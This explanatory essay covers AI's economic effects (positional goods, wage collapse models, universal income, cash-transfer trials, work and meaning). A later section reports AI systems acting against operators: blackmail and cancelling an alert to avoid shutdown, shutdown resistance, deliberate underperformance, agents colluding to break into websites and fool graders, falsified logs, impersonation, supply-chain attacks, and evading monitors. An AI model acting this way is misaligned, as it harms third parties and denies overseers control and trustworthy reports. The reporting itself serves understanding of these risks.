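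In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm from misuse. Machines have to take over nearly all of an economy's essential tasks to make it much richer, but an attacker may need to disrupt only one to damage it. An AI that was superhuman at programming and mediocre at everything else would do little to increase the supply of houses or nurses, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

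## Whether cheap goods would make a good life for everyone

Cheap goods wouldn't guarantee everyone a good life, even if the machines worked and did what people asked. Farms and factories could run themselves, and a washing machine could cost as little as a glass of tap water does now, but factories still couldn't make some of the things people want. People without wages might be unable to pay for those things, and many people get more from a job than money.

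### What stays scarce

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch described *positional goods*, which lose value as more people get them, or which only a few people can have. When one family buys a washing machine, the neighbours' machine works as well as before. But a quiet beach gets less quiet with every family that arrives, and a law degree helps less in getting a job once every applicant has one. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

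A home is partly an ordinary good and partly a positional one. Robots could put up the walls cheaply, but they can't make more land beside the park. Suppose a family takes home $5,000 a month and spends all of it, including $1,900 on food and manufactured goods. If those goods become free and the family's income stays the same, it has $1,900 a month to spare. Every other family in the city has a similar windfall, and many would like a better-placed home. If nobody builds new homes and each family puts half its windfall into bidding for a better location, rents go up by $950 a month.

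| Monthly spending | Today | Goods become free | After families bid for homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and manufactured goods | $1,900 | $0 | $0 |
| Rent | $1,800 | $1,800 | $2,750 |
| Services such as childcare | $1,300 | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| Left over | $0 | $1,900 | $950 |

The family is still better off than it was, but its landlord has taken half the gain in higher rent, and it lives in the same flat. If it also lost its wages and received, say, $2,500 a month from the government, it could have plenty of food and still face eviction, because its home and services cost $3,100 a month even at the old rent.

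Musk has promised that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*. Robots might well give everyone a large flat with a beautiful kitchen. But a penthouse is on the top floor, and in a 50-storey tower with one flat on each floor, only one family can live there.

Rents might rise less than in the table, or even fall. Robots could build more homes wherever the law allows. People without jobs wouldn't need to live near an office, and a short commute is much of what tenants in big cities pay for. Some would move to places where land is cheap, though homes by the sea would still go to whoever could pay the most.

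Energy and raw materials limit the supply of ordinary goods too. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) count land, minerals and sunlight among the things in fixed supply. They put chips in a different category because a shortage of chips lasts only until somebody builds more factories.

Other people's attention is also scarce. If everyone wants to sing for an hour to an audience of 100 people, everyone has to spend 100 hours listening to others. Machines could listen instead, but many singers would want a human audience. Status is limited too, since only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth. The political scientist Rafizadeh expects that people with a generous income and free housing would still want a larger house than their neighbour's. Having many small competitions can soften this rivalry, though, since someone who is poor by the city's standards may be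 the best chess player in the local club.

Goods that cost almost nothing to make can also stay expensive when the law gives one company the exclusive right to sell them. When the hepatitis C drug Sovaldi went on sale in the United States in 2013, a course of treatment cost $84,000, although researchers estimated that manufacturers could make it for less than $200. The patent holder needed to recover the cost of research, which AI might reduce. But if a few companies own the AI that discovers new drugs, a cure for Alzheimer's disease could be found that patients can't afford.

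Lasting scarcity is a serious objection to Musk's claim that money will stop mattering. But everyone might still be able to eat well and see a doctor, as long as they have enough income to pay for housing and whatever else stays scarce.

### Wages before and after full automation

Korinek and Suh model what might happen to wages as AI approaches the ability to do every task that people can do. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine would need for each. Over time, machines become able to do tasks that need more computing. As with Jones and Tonetti's weak links, extra output from some tasks can't easily make up for too little from others.

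As in the simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, automation raises wages at first. But as the number of human-only tasks shrinks, there are eventually more workers than those tasks require. The surplus workers have to do things that machines can also do, and no employer will pay them more than it would pay for a machine. Since all the workers in the basic model are alike and can change jobs, everyone's wage then falls to that level.

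This can happen long before machines are able to do everything. In the simulations, the economy starts with enough machines to do the work of 4.6 people for each actual worker. If nobody built any more, wages would reach the floor once machines could do

4.6 / (4.6 + 1) = 82% of tasks.

Building more machines postpones this point, because workers then don't have to fill in on automated tasks. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation is too fast, wages may fall even when some tasks always remain for people.

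Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| AGI in 5 years | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
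| A burst of automation | Many tasks at once, the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the numbers chosen for the simulations, the wage "collapses" to about 36% of its starting level, not to zero. In the two AGI scenarios it then stays there while the economy grows 18% a year, doubling about every four years. A worker would see other people's incomes soar but couldn't earn a share of the gains by working harder.

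The model has one household that stands for everybody and owns all the machines. Its wage collapses, but its income from the machines more than makes up for that. A real country with the same output could have a few very rich owners and millions of people trying to live on a third of their old pay. Whether people would be poor therefore depends on who owns the machines, not only on how far wages fall.

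Several changes to the model alter the path of wages. If land or minerals earn a tenth of all income, wages fall to the level of machines after about 25 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, because the shortage limits how many machines are worth building. If AI also speeds up research, wages can start rising again after the collapse, since better technology makes each hour of work produce more. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of top workers may earn more and more while everyone else's pay drops.

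A society could also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough such jobs, wages would keep rising even after machines could do everything. Reserving the jobs reduces output only slightly at first, but in the simulation the country eventually gives up nearly all the output it could have had. Even so, voters might prefer secure jobs and slower growth to a boom that mostly benefits the owners of machines.

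The dates and percentages depend heavily on numbers that Korinek and Suh assumed. I put more weight on their reason for expecting wages to fall before all work is automated, because it assumes only that workers can move between jobs and that machines are cheap. A government that waits for full automation before it replaces lost wages could act years too late.

### Cheques from the Treasury

Musk wants the state to pay people directly. A *universal basic income* is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work, that covers basic needs. Musk proposes a "universal high income", which would be enough to live well on. In April 2026 he wrote that the payments would not cause inflation because AI and robots would produce goods "far in excess of the increase in the money supply" (The Washington Times, 2026).

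Economists have an equation for checking this claim:

money × velocity = prices × output

*Velocity* is the number of times a year that people spend the average dollar. Both sides of the equation equal total spending. In round numbers, the United States has $22 trillion of money, and people spend it 1.4 times a year on about $31 trillion of output.

Suppose the Treasury sends $50,000 a year to each of roughly 265 million adults, at a cost of about $13 trillion a year. If the government creates all of it as new money, the money supply grows by 60% in the first year. If the velocity of money and output stay the same, prices also rise by 60%. If output grows by 20%, the top of Amodei's range, prices still rise by a third. Prices stay level only if output also grows by 60%.

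A smaller cheque could work. At the 18% growth in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, the government could create about $4 trillion in the first year without raising prices, or some $15,000 for each adult. The payment would grow with the economy and reach $50,000 after a little over seven years. At today's growth of about 2%, the government could pay each adult only about $1,700 without raising prices. All these figures are upper limits, because banks also create money when they lend, which would reduce the amount the government could create.

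Slow spending can delay the inflation that new money causes. The US money supply grew by about a quarter in the first year of the pandemic, but people stuck at home spent more slowly and prices barely moved. Then spending picked up while goods were still in short supply, and in June 2022 inflation reached 9.1%. Something similar could happen if frightened workers saved their first cheques and spent them all later.

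The timing is the weakest part of Musk's plan. An insurer that replaces 1,000 clerks with software may sell no more insurance than before. The clerks need money at once, but the economy isn't producing anything extra for them to buy. If office jobs disappear before robots can build houses and grow food, the cheques will arrive years before the goods that are supposed to keep prices down.

The government could avoid creating money by taxing the owners of the machines. The cheques would then move spending power between groups without changing the total much. But $13 trillion is more than 40% of US output, and the government would have to raise it on top of the taxes that already pay for schools, pensions and the army. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* notes that even sympathetic readers have struggled to find a dollar figure or a funding plan in Musk's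 proposal.

The equation also covers only average prices. If the price of clothes falls by half and rents double, the average may hardly move. Pratyush Rai, a critic quoted in HNGN's *Elon Musk Suggests Federal 'Universal High Income' to Combat Job Losses* (2026), warned that giving everyone a high income could increase competition for housing and education. This happens to the family's windfall in the table, and producing other goods faster doesn't prevent it.

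Fortune (2026) reported that Musk sees AI and robots as the only solution to the US debt crisis, but the deflation he predicts would increase the real value of debts. If prices fall 5% a year for ten years, repaying a $300,000 mortgage will take as much money as it would then take to buy goods that cost about $500,000 today. Whether borrowers could manage this depends on their incomes. If output grows by 18% and prices fall by 10%, total income in dollars still rises by about 6%, so the country as a whole could pay its debts more easily, but a homeowner who had lost a salary could not.

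According to Lichtenberg, Vinod Khosla supports a universal basic income but warns that falling wages and prices could deepen inequality if politicians fail to share out the gains.

### What people do with free money

The best evidence on large cash payments comes from a trial by OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes its results. The trial gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, while a control group of 2,000 got $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40 and had low or moderate household incomes. These averaged about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised average household income by roughly 40%.

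The recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and the share who were working or looking for work was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners cut back by about as much. For every dollar a recipient got, the household earned about 28 cents less, so its total income still rose by most of the payment.

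Most of the free time went into leisure. The researchers found no sign that people used it to get better jobs, and no significant increase overall in the number who completed a degree. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* describes one father, Nathan, who halved his 50-hour week to go fishing and fix cars with his four-year-old son. Another recipient, Shawn, had been working 72 hours a week and took a break to play video games. Neither choice would count as career progress, but both men seem to have valued the time.

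Recipients reported greater well-being than the control group in the first year, but the difference had gone by the second. They may have got used to the money or started to worry about losing it. OpenResearch also found that the payments led recipients to consider work more important, both for individuals and for society.

Alaska offers a longer test on a whole population. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund it built with oil money. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a mix of other states weighted to resemble it. They found that the dividend had no effect on employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. They think some people worked less, while dividend spending in local shops created jobs for others. *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market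 Outcomes* (2022) used changes in the size of the dividend and found that each extra $1,000 per person shrank the labour market by 0.8% over a year, a slightly less favourable result.

Alaska's dividend is far too small to live on. In 2025 the governor proposed about $3,900 a person, but lawmakers settled on $1,000, the smallest dividend ever after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) puts the fund at $83 billion and the cost of the 2025 dividend at $685.3 million, which works out to about $121,000 in the fund for each person who gets a payment. If the fund earned 5% a year, it could pay each of them about $6,000 a year, but the state also uses it to cover 50 to 60% of its running costs. To pay everyone $50,000 a year, the fund would have to be more than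 eight times as large and pay for nothing else. Lawmakers have also approved larger dividends in election years since 2020, according to Juneau Empire, which should worry anyone who expects to live on the dividend alone.

Neither case tests a world without jobs. In both, nearly everyone else kept working and producing what the recipients bought. The recipients could go back to work if they needed more money, and those in the trial knew the payments would end after three years. A thousand people spread across 19 counties also can't push up rents the way a whole country might. The studies are good evidence that people don't stop working when they get some extra cash, but they can't show how people would live if the cash were all they had.

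### Keynes and the 15-hour week

Rich countries have already had a chance to use their greater wealth to work less. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. He thought people would then need to work only about 15 hours a week, mainly to stay contented.

Keynes was right about how much richer people would become. American output per person is now roughly seven times what it was in 1930. But people still work much more than the 780 hours a year his forecast implies. By the OECD's figures, the average American worker works about 1,800 hours a year, or 35 a week averaged over all 52 weeks. The German average is about 1,340, or 26 a week, partly because more people work part-time. Both figures were well over 2,000 hours a year in 1929.

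Hours per worker understate how much free time people have gained, because people now start work later in life and often spend 20 years in retirement. This measure also leaves out women's move from unpaid work at home into paid jobs. Even so, people have taken most of their gains as goods and services.

Keynes separated the needs people have whatever their neighbours own from those they feel only because meeting them puts them above others, and he admitted that the second kind might have no limit. Competition for such positional goods can keep people at work even when they would rather have more time. If all the lawyers in a town halve their hours, the same families still get the best houses, but a lawyer who does it alone may miss out on one.

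Another possible reason is that many people like their jobs, or like what the money buys. If machines did the work, people who are mainly trapped in a competition for houses might feel relieved that wages no longer decided who got them, but those who enjoy being good at a job that somebody needs would lose something that money can't replace.

### Life without being needed

Musk expects work to become something like gardening. Il Foglio (2026) reports that he compares it to growing tomatoes for pleasure and sharing them with friends, even though you could buy them at the supermarket. Many people do enjoy gardening, but most gardeners also have a job, a pension they earned or a family that relies on them, so they don't need the tomatoes to make them feel useful.

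Research on unemployment shows how bad life without a job can be. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had dropped its fee. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (2009), by Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser, combined the results of more than 300 studies and found that, on average, 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people in work. The gap is partly because people in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs, but studies that followed the same people over time found that losing a job also worsened their mental health.

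Retired people don't work either, and many of them are content. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used surveys that followed the same Germans for years. They found that people who had been unemployed for a long time became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they had no job before or after and their days had hardly changed. These retirees were no longer failing to do what others expected of them. If nobody were expected to have a job, much of the shame of unemployment might disappear.

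Shame isn't the whole explanation, however. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some people paid work, others the same amount in cash, and the rest neither. The work improved well-being much more than the cash did, and 66% of those given work were willing to continue temporarily for no pay. Refugees in a camp have few other things to do, so the effect may be smaller for people with clubs to join and money to travel. But the experiment separates the effect of work from that of income, which most studies of unemployment can't fully do.

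Retirement has drawbacks as well. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis found in *Mental Retirement* (2010) that people in their early sixties did worse on memory tests in countries where more of them had already stopped working. Retired people have usually spent decades in a job, and many feel they have earned their rest. Nobody has much evidence on how 20-year-olds would fare if they knew no employer would ever need them.

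Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a world where machines have solved every practical problem. He calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy", since people could still fill their days with sport, study and raising children. With "deep redundancy", these activities also lose their practical purpose. People wouldn't need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or study if a machine could put knowledge straight into their brains. A robot might be better than a parent at calming a baby.

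He thinks people could still live well because they could feel intense pleasure, have rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves goals that rule out easy solutions. Marathon runners already set themselves such goals, since a taxi would cover the 42 kilometres faster. This answers part of the worry, but a runner chooses the goal and can drop it without letting anyone down. Most parents feel differently about getting up for a crying baby, because the baby needs them.

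Some of that need could survive, because people often want something from a particular person. A grandmother who looks forward to her grandson's visit doesn't want a robot in his place, even if it plays cards better. Bostrom includes such ties among the things that could still give people a purpose. However capable machines become, these ties can last as long as people keep wanting each other's company. But if a lonely man finds a chatbot easier to talk to and stops phoning his brother, the brother loses someone who needed him.

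## Whether AI systems already act against their operators

Plans for sharing the wealth that machines produce depend on the machines doing what people ask. By November 2026, AI systems had broken their operators' rules many times, first in tests that researchers designed to provoke violations and later on the live internet. Investigators learned much of what they know about the reasons from the systems' *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while it works out what to do. When investigators write that an agent "believed" something, they are usually describing that text, not claiming that the agent has an inner life.

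### Staged tests

The best-known test is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models access to the email of an invented company. As the philosopher Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Claude learned from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did this in 96% of runs in the main version of the test, and some models from other companies did it nearly as often.

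These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers had closed off most of the gentler options and put the affair where the model would find it. When Lynch and colleagues asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. Tests will therefore overstate the safety of a model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested.

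In a more extreme version of the test, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room and would die without help. The model could cancel the emergency alert, and most models did so in at least some runs. No other test described here comes as close to the fear that machines will dispose of people. But the model's reason to cancel the alert applied only to the executive, and the test did not address whether humans in general were worth keeping.

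Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit, ran a simpler test of whether models let people switch them off. They gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer more problems. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95% of runs.

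At first, the models were told to finish the list but were given no instruction to accept the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team explained that the shutdown was meant to wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. That explanation should have increased resistance in a model that was trying to save itself.

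Thorstad concludes that these results are weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The test covered a single task in which nobody could come to harm, and one model caused most of the problem once the instructions were clear. He is right about the limits of the task, but the fact that the problem was mostly in one model is less reassuring, because one widely used model that ignores a clear instruction could do plenty of damage.

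OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, looked for *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately hides or distorts information that its user would want. In one scenario, OpenAI's o3 model read that it wouldn't be released if it did too well on a chemistry test, and it gave some wrong answers on purpose. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 acted covertly in 13% of trials. After the researchers trained it to reason from a written rule against such behaviour, the rate fell to 0.4%.

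That is a large improvement, but some of it may have come from the models suspecting a test. After the training, they mentioned more often that they might be in one, and the researchers found that this suspicion by itself made covert actions rarer. Even a rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 covert actions in a million situations like those in the tests, although most ordinary tasks give a model much less reason to act covertly.

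### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Two were staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

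OpenAI had assigned tens of thousands of agents to ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and retrieve a *flag*, a secret string that proves it got in. The instructions ruled out any other route. But ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises can't be solved through the intended flaw, so many agents had an impossible task. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

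OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Some agents with impossible exercises found they could leave notes for one another in a shared software store, and about 1,200 agents eventually used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the exercises. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained each flag, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the grader. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked.

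OpenAI had no grader checking how the agents got their flags, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

This finding changed the accepted account of the motive. Many of the agents were already confident that their exercise had no solution, and they were looking for a way to make a false success look real. In July, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the exercises.

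The 1,200 were a small fraction of the agents OpenAI had launched. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, over 90% joined in. They recognized in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group. At least one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in certain settings, which might explain why so many of these agents obeyed one another. The investigators had no mandate to look into this.

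Some of the agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their run or ruin their score, so that the others could learn about the grader. One agent, which had a much larger budget than most, gave out hundreds of assignments and had others recruit volunteers for such experiments. Another told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". As Bostrom noted, software that can copy itself needn't protect every copy. Such self-sacrifice isn't obviously safer than self-preservation, because a group willing to sacrifice its members can carry out plans that no single agent could.

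At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, though all those the investigators noticed were small trials. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated grader, not people, but anyone relying on the same records would also have been misled.

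Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of those that lost access waited for it to come back. The agent that gave out so many assignments had already stopped pursuing Hugging Face, after other agents found no connection between it and the exercise.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details, although the investigators say it removed nothing important beyond what they mention. They didn't examine how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The evidence ran to about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse most of it. They write that they can't rule out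 that it misled them.

### Other attacks on real targets

Anthropic has also disclosed that its models broke into three real organizations during misconfigured tests. The software developer Willison (2026) notes that in some of these tests, a contractor called Irregular hosted the environment that mistakenly gave Claude internet access.

Another case began with an even simpler mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm's engineers had invented a company for a model to attack, without realizing that the name matched a real internet domain. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model went after the real domain. By Willison's account, it mistook the real website for part of the exercise. The model should have checked its target, but it didn't disobey anyone. Cases like this show that AI agents can be dangerous, but they provide little evidence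 about misalignment.

The most troubling conduct toward individual people came to light on 28 July, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It had been running hacking exercises on simulated networks, with internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs.

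| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 21% figure for Mythos 5 may be higher than the rate at which it would misbehave if each run started from scratch. Most of the actions came from one long line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

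In the worst case, an agent attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. It proposed the code to a public software project, researched the project's maintainers, and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

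Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI hadn't told it not to. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several that were off limits, but didn't cover what the agents could do on the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think the exercise had no permitted solution. AISI still can't say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

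In October, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested how agents running on Google's models react to an impossible task by asking them for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that don't exist. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that the agents had instructions never to stop or give up. About 40 of them began searching the website of Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, for administrators' passwords and test records.

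Epoch's staff noticed and opened a message line so the agents could contact them directly. In three hours, the agents made 36,411 requests to the site, or about five a minute per agent, and sent 487 messages, in some of which they posed as Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs then moved the tests to a copy of the site, but several agents kept looking for ways to reach the real one. They also set up a shared message board, as OpenAI's agents had done in July.

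Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents got no private data. Trajectory Labs says it never asked for break-ins or impersonation, but admits it should have got Epoch's permission and added more safeguards. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended the tests on 2 November and that Epoch hasn't independently confirmed that the agents were running on Gemini. If they were, models from three competing companies have now shown similar behaviour, so a quirk in one company's training is unlikely to be the cause.

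IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes the company Manifold Security's list of 59 public cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators hadn't intended. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose these cases and fully explained the cause in only 24% of them. Nobody knows how common such incidents are, because nobody has published how many agents were in use or how many incidents went unreported.

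### Bad tests, eagerness or a search for power

Careless testing can explain only part of the agents' behavior. Testers gave agents impossible tasks and internet access, and some testers switched off filters that protect the public versions, which explains how the agents reached real targets. But ExploitGym's instructions were clear about what the agents could do, and in some of AISI's runs, the agent went out of bounds even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly. Five other models stayed within the rules under similar conditions, although they may have been less capable.

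Ordinary businesses also set up AI agents badly. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research. The case came to light in September. If agents behave well only when their permissions and instructions are perfect, most offices won't be able to use them safely.

Over-eagerness fits more of the evidence. Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber told ITPro that an agent optimizes for finishing its task and "doesn't reliably understand the boundaries a human employee would take for granted". AISI also thinks the agents in its tests acted as they did to complete the exercise. But Cragg's description doesn't fit the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which recognized the boundary and crossed it.

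Eagerness and power-seeking also overlap, as they do in Omohundro's chess robot. The Hugging Face agents collected passwords, took control of servers, gained recruits and looked for ways to falsify the records, all to pass an exam. This makes the incident one of the best real examples so far of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence.

These incidents fall far short of the takeover that pessimists fear. The agents sought access only while it might improve their scores, and their work lasted days. To take over, AI systems would have to pursue a goal for months or years, keep going after people tried to stop them, and run their own power stations and chip factories.

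No case shows an AI system judging humans to be unnecessary. The agents mostly treated people as gatekeepers to get past, if they considered people at all. In AISI's worst case, the agent invented identities because it needed a human to approve its code. But an AI system can harm people without judging them useless, and an agent that will deceive a stranger to finish an exercise might do worse for a goal it was trained more strongly to pursue.

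### Whether newer models behave better

OpenAI claims that AI systems already act against their operators. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a test of whether a model stays within its permitted scope when a task is hard or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public version's safeguards, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

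An independent test gave the opposite ranking. In September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI's launch announcement left out such independent findings, though the accompanying technical document described them.

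Both sets of results could be accurate. The exercises were different, and OpenAI designed its own after an incident it had studied closely, so it may have trained Astra to avoid that particular kind of misconduct. A more capable model may also get further with an attack once it starts one, so Astra could have a higher rate than earlier models even if it were no more inclined to attack. The higher rate would still mean more risk for the people who maintain the software.

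A score of 0% doesn't mean that the behaviour never happens. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model that fails in 3% of trials has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 trials without failing. So even after a perfect record in 100 trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. Testers need thousands of trials to rule out rare failures, and the trials have to resemble the situations in which a model might fail.

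Clearer instructions worked in the shutdown tests but are only a partial remedy here. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in AISI's tests, Astra still exceeded its limits in a minority of cases even when the instructions stated them explicitly. More encouragingly, the same article reports that Apollo Research found Astra falsified data much less often than Sol.

Developers have generally rated the danger as low. In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic judged the risk of Claude Opus 4 acting on its own in ways that would contribute significantly to a catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. None of the 2026 incidents came close to a catastrophe, so they don't contradict that rating. But Opus 4 was much less capable than Mythos 5, and companies have an interest in rating their own products as safe.

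It is also getting harder to tell why a model behaves well. OpenAI admits that Astra's results have limits because the model can recognize some tests. Futurum reports that Astra's chain of thought is shorter and more compressed than Sol's, which gives people and monitoring software less to examine. When testers pushed it to, Astra could also deliberately underperform without alerting monitors built to catch this. OpenAI has responded by monitoring its models more widely for misaligned behaviour and calling for audit methods that don't depend on chain of thought. The monitors need testing too, and on 23 November AISI published a case study in which one choice in the design of such tests could undermine claims that a monitor was reliable.

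## Whether the benefits justify the risk

Nobody can yet show that the most capable AI systems are safe, so building a superintelligence would be a gamble. Some gambles are worth taking. A patient with a failing heart may agree to an operation that kills one patient in ten, because they would probably die without it. To judge whether superintelligence is similar, we need some idea of how likely a catastrophe is, how much people stand to gain, and how much safer waiting would make the attempt.

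### How likely researchers think catastrophe is

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks how likely progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in the 2023 survey. In the next round, the median doubled to 10% while the mean rose only to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article in Portfolio. The means are higher because a minority of researchers give very high answers. About a quarter put the chance at 25% or more.

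A researcher who answers 10% may be counting futures in which people live on without any say, as well as those in which everyone dies. The question sets no deadline for either outcome.

The sample is another weakness. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023, and only about 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less. AI Impacts published the answers in September 2026, but they date from December 2024, before the attack on Hugging Face.

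Small changes in wording can also change forecasts a great deal. When AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, they gave a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, and adds that the surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

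Other groups give very different answers. At a public event at Harvard on the dangers of AI, the audience's mean answer to a slightly altered version of the extinction question was 50.5%, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, though someone can take a 10% risk seriously and still worry more about something that is already happening.

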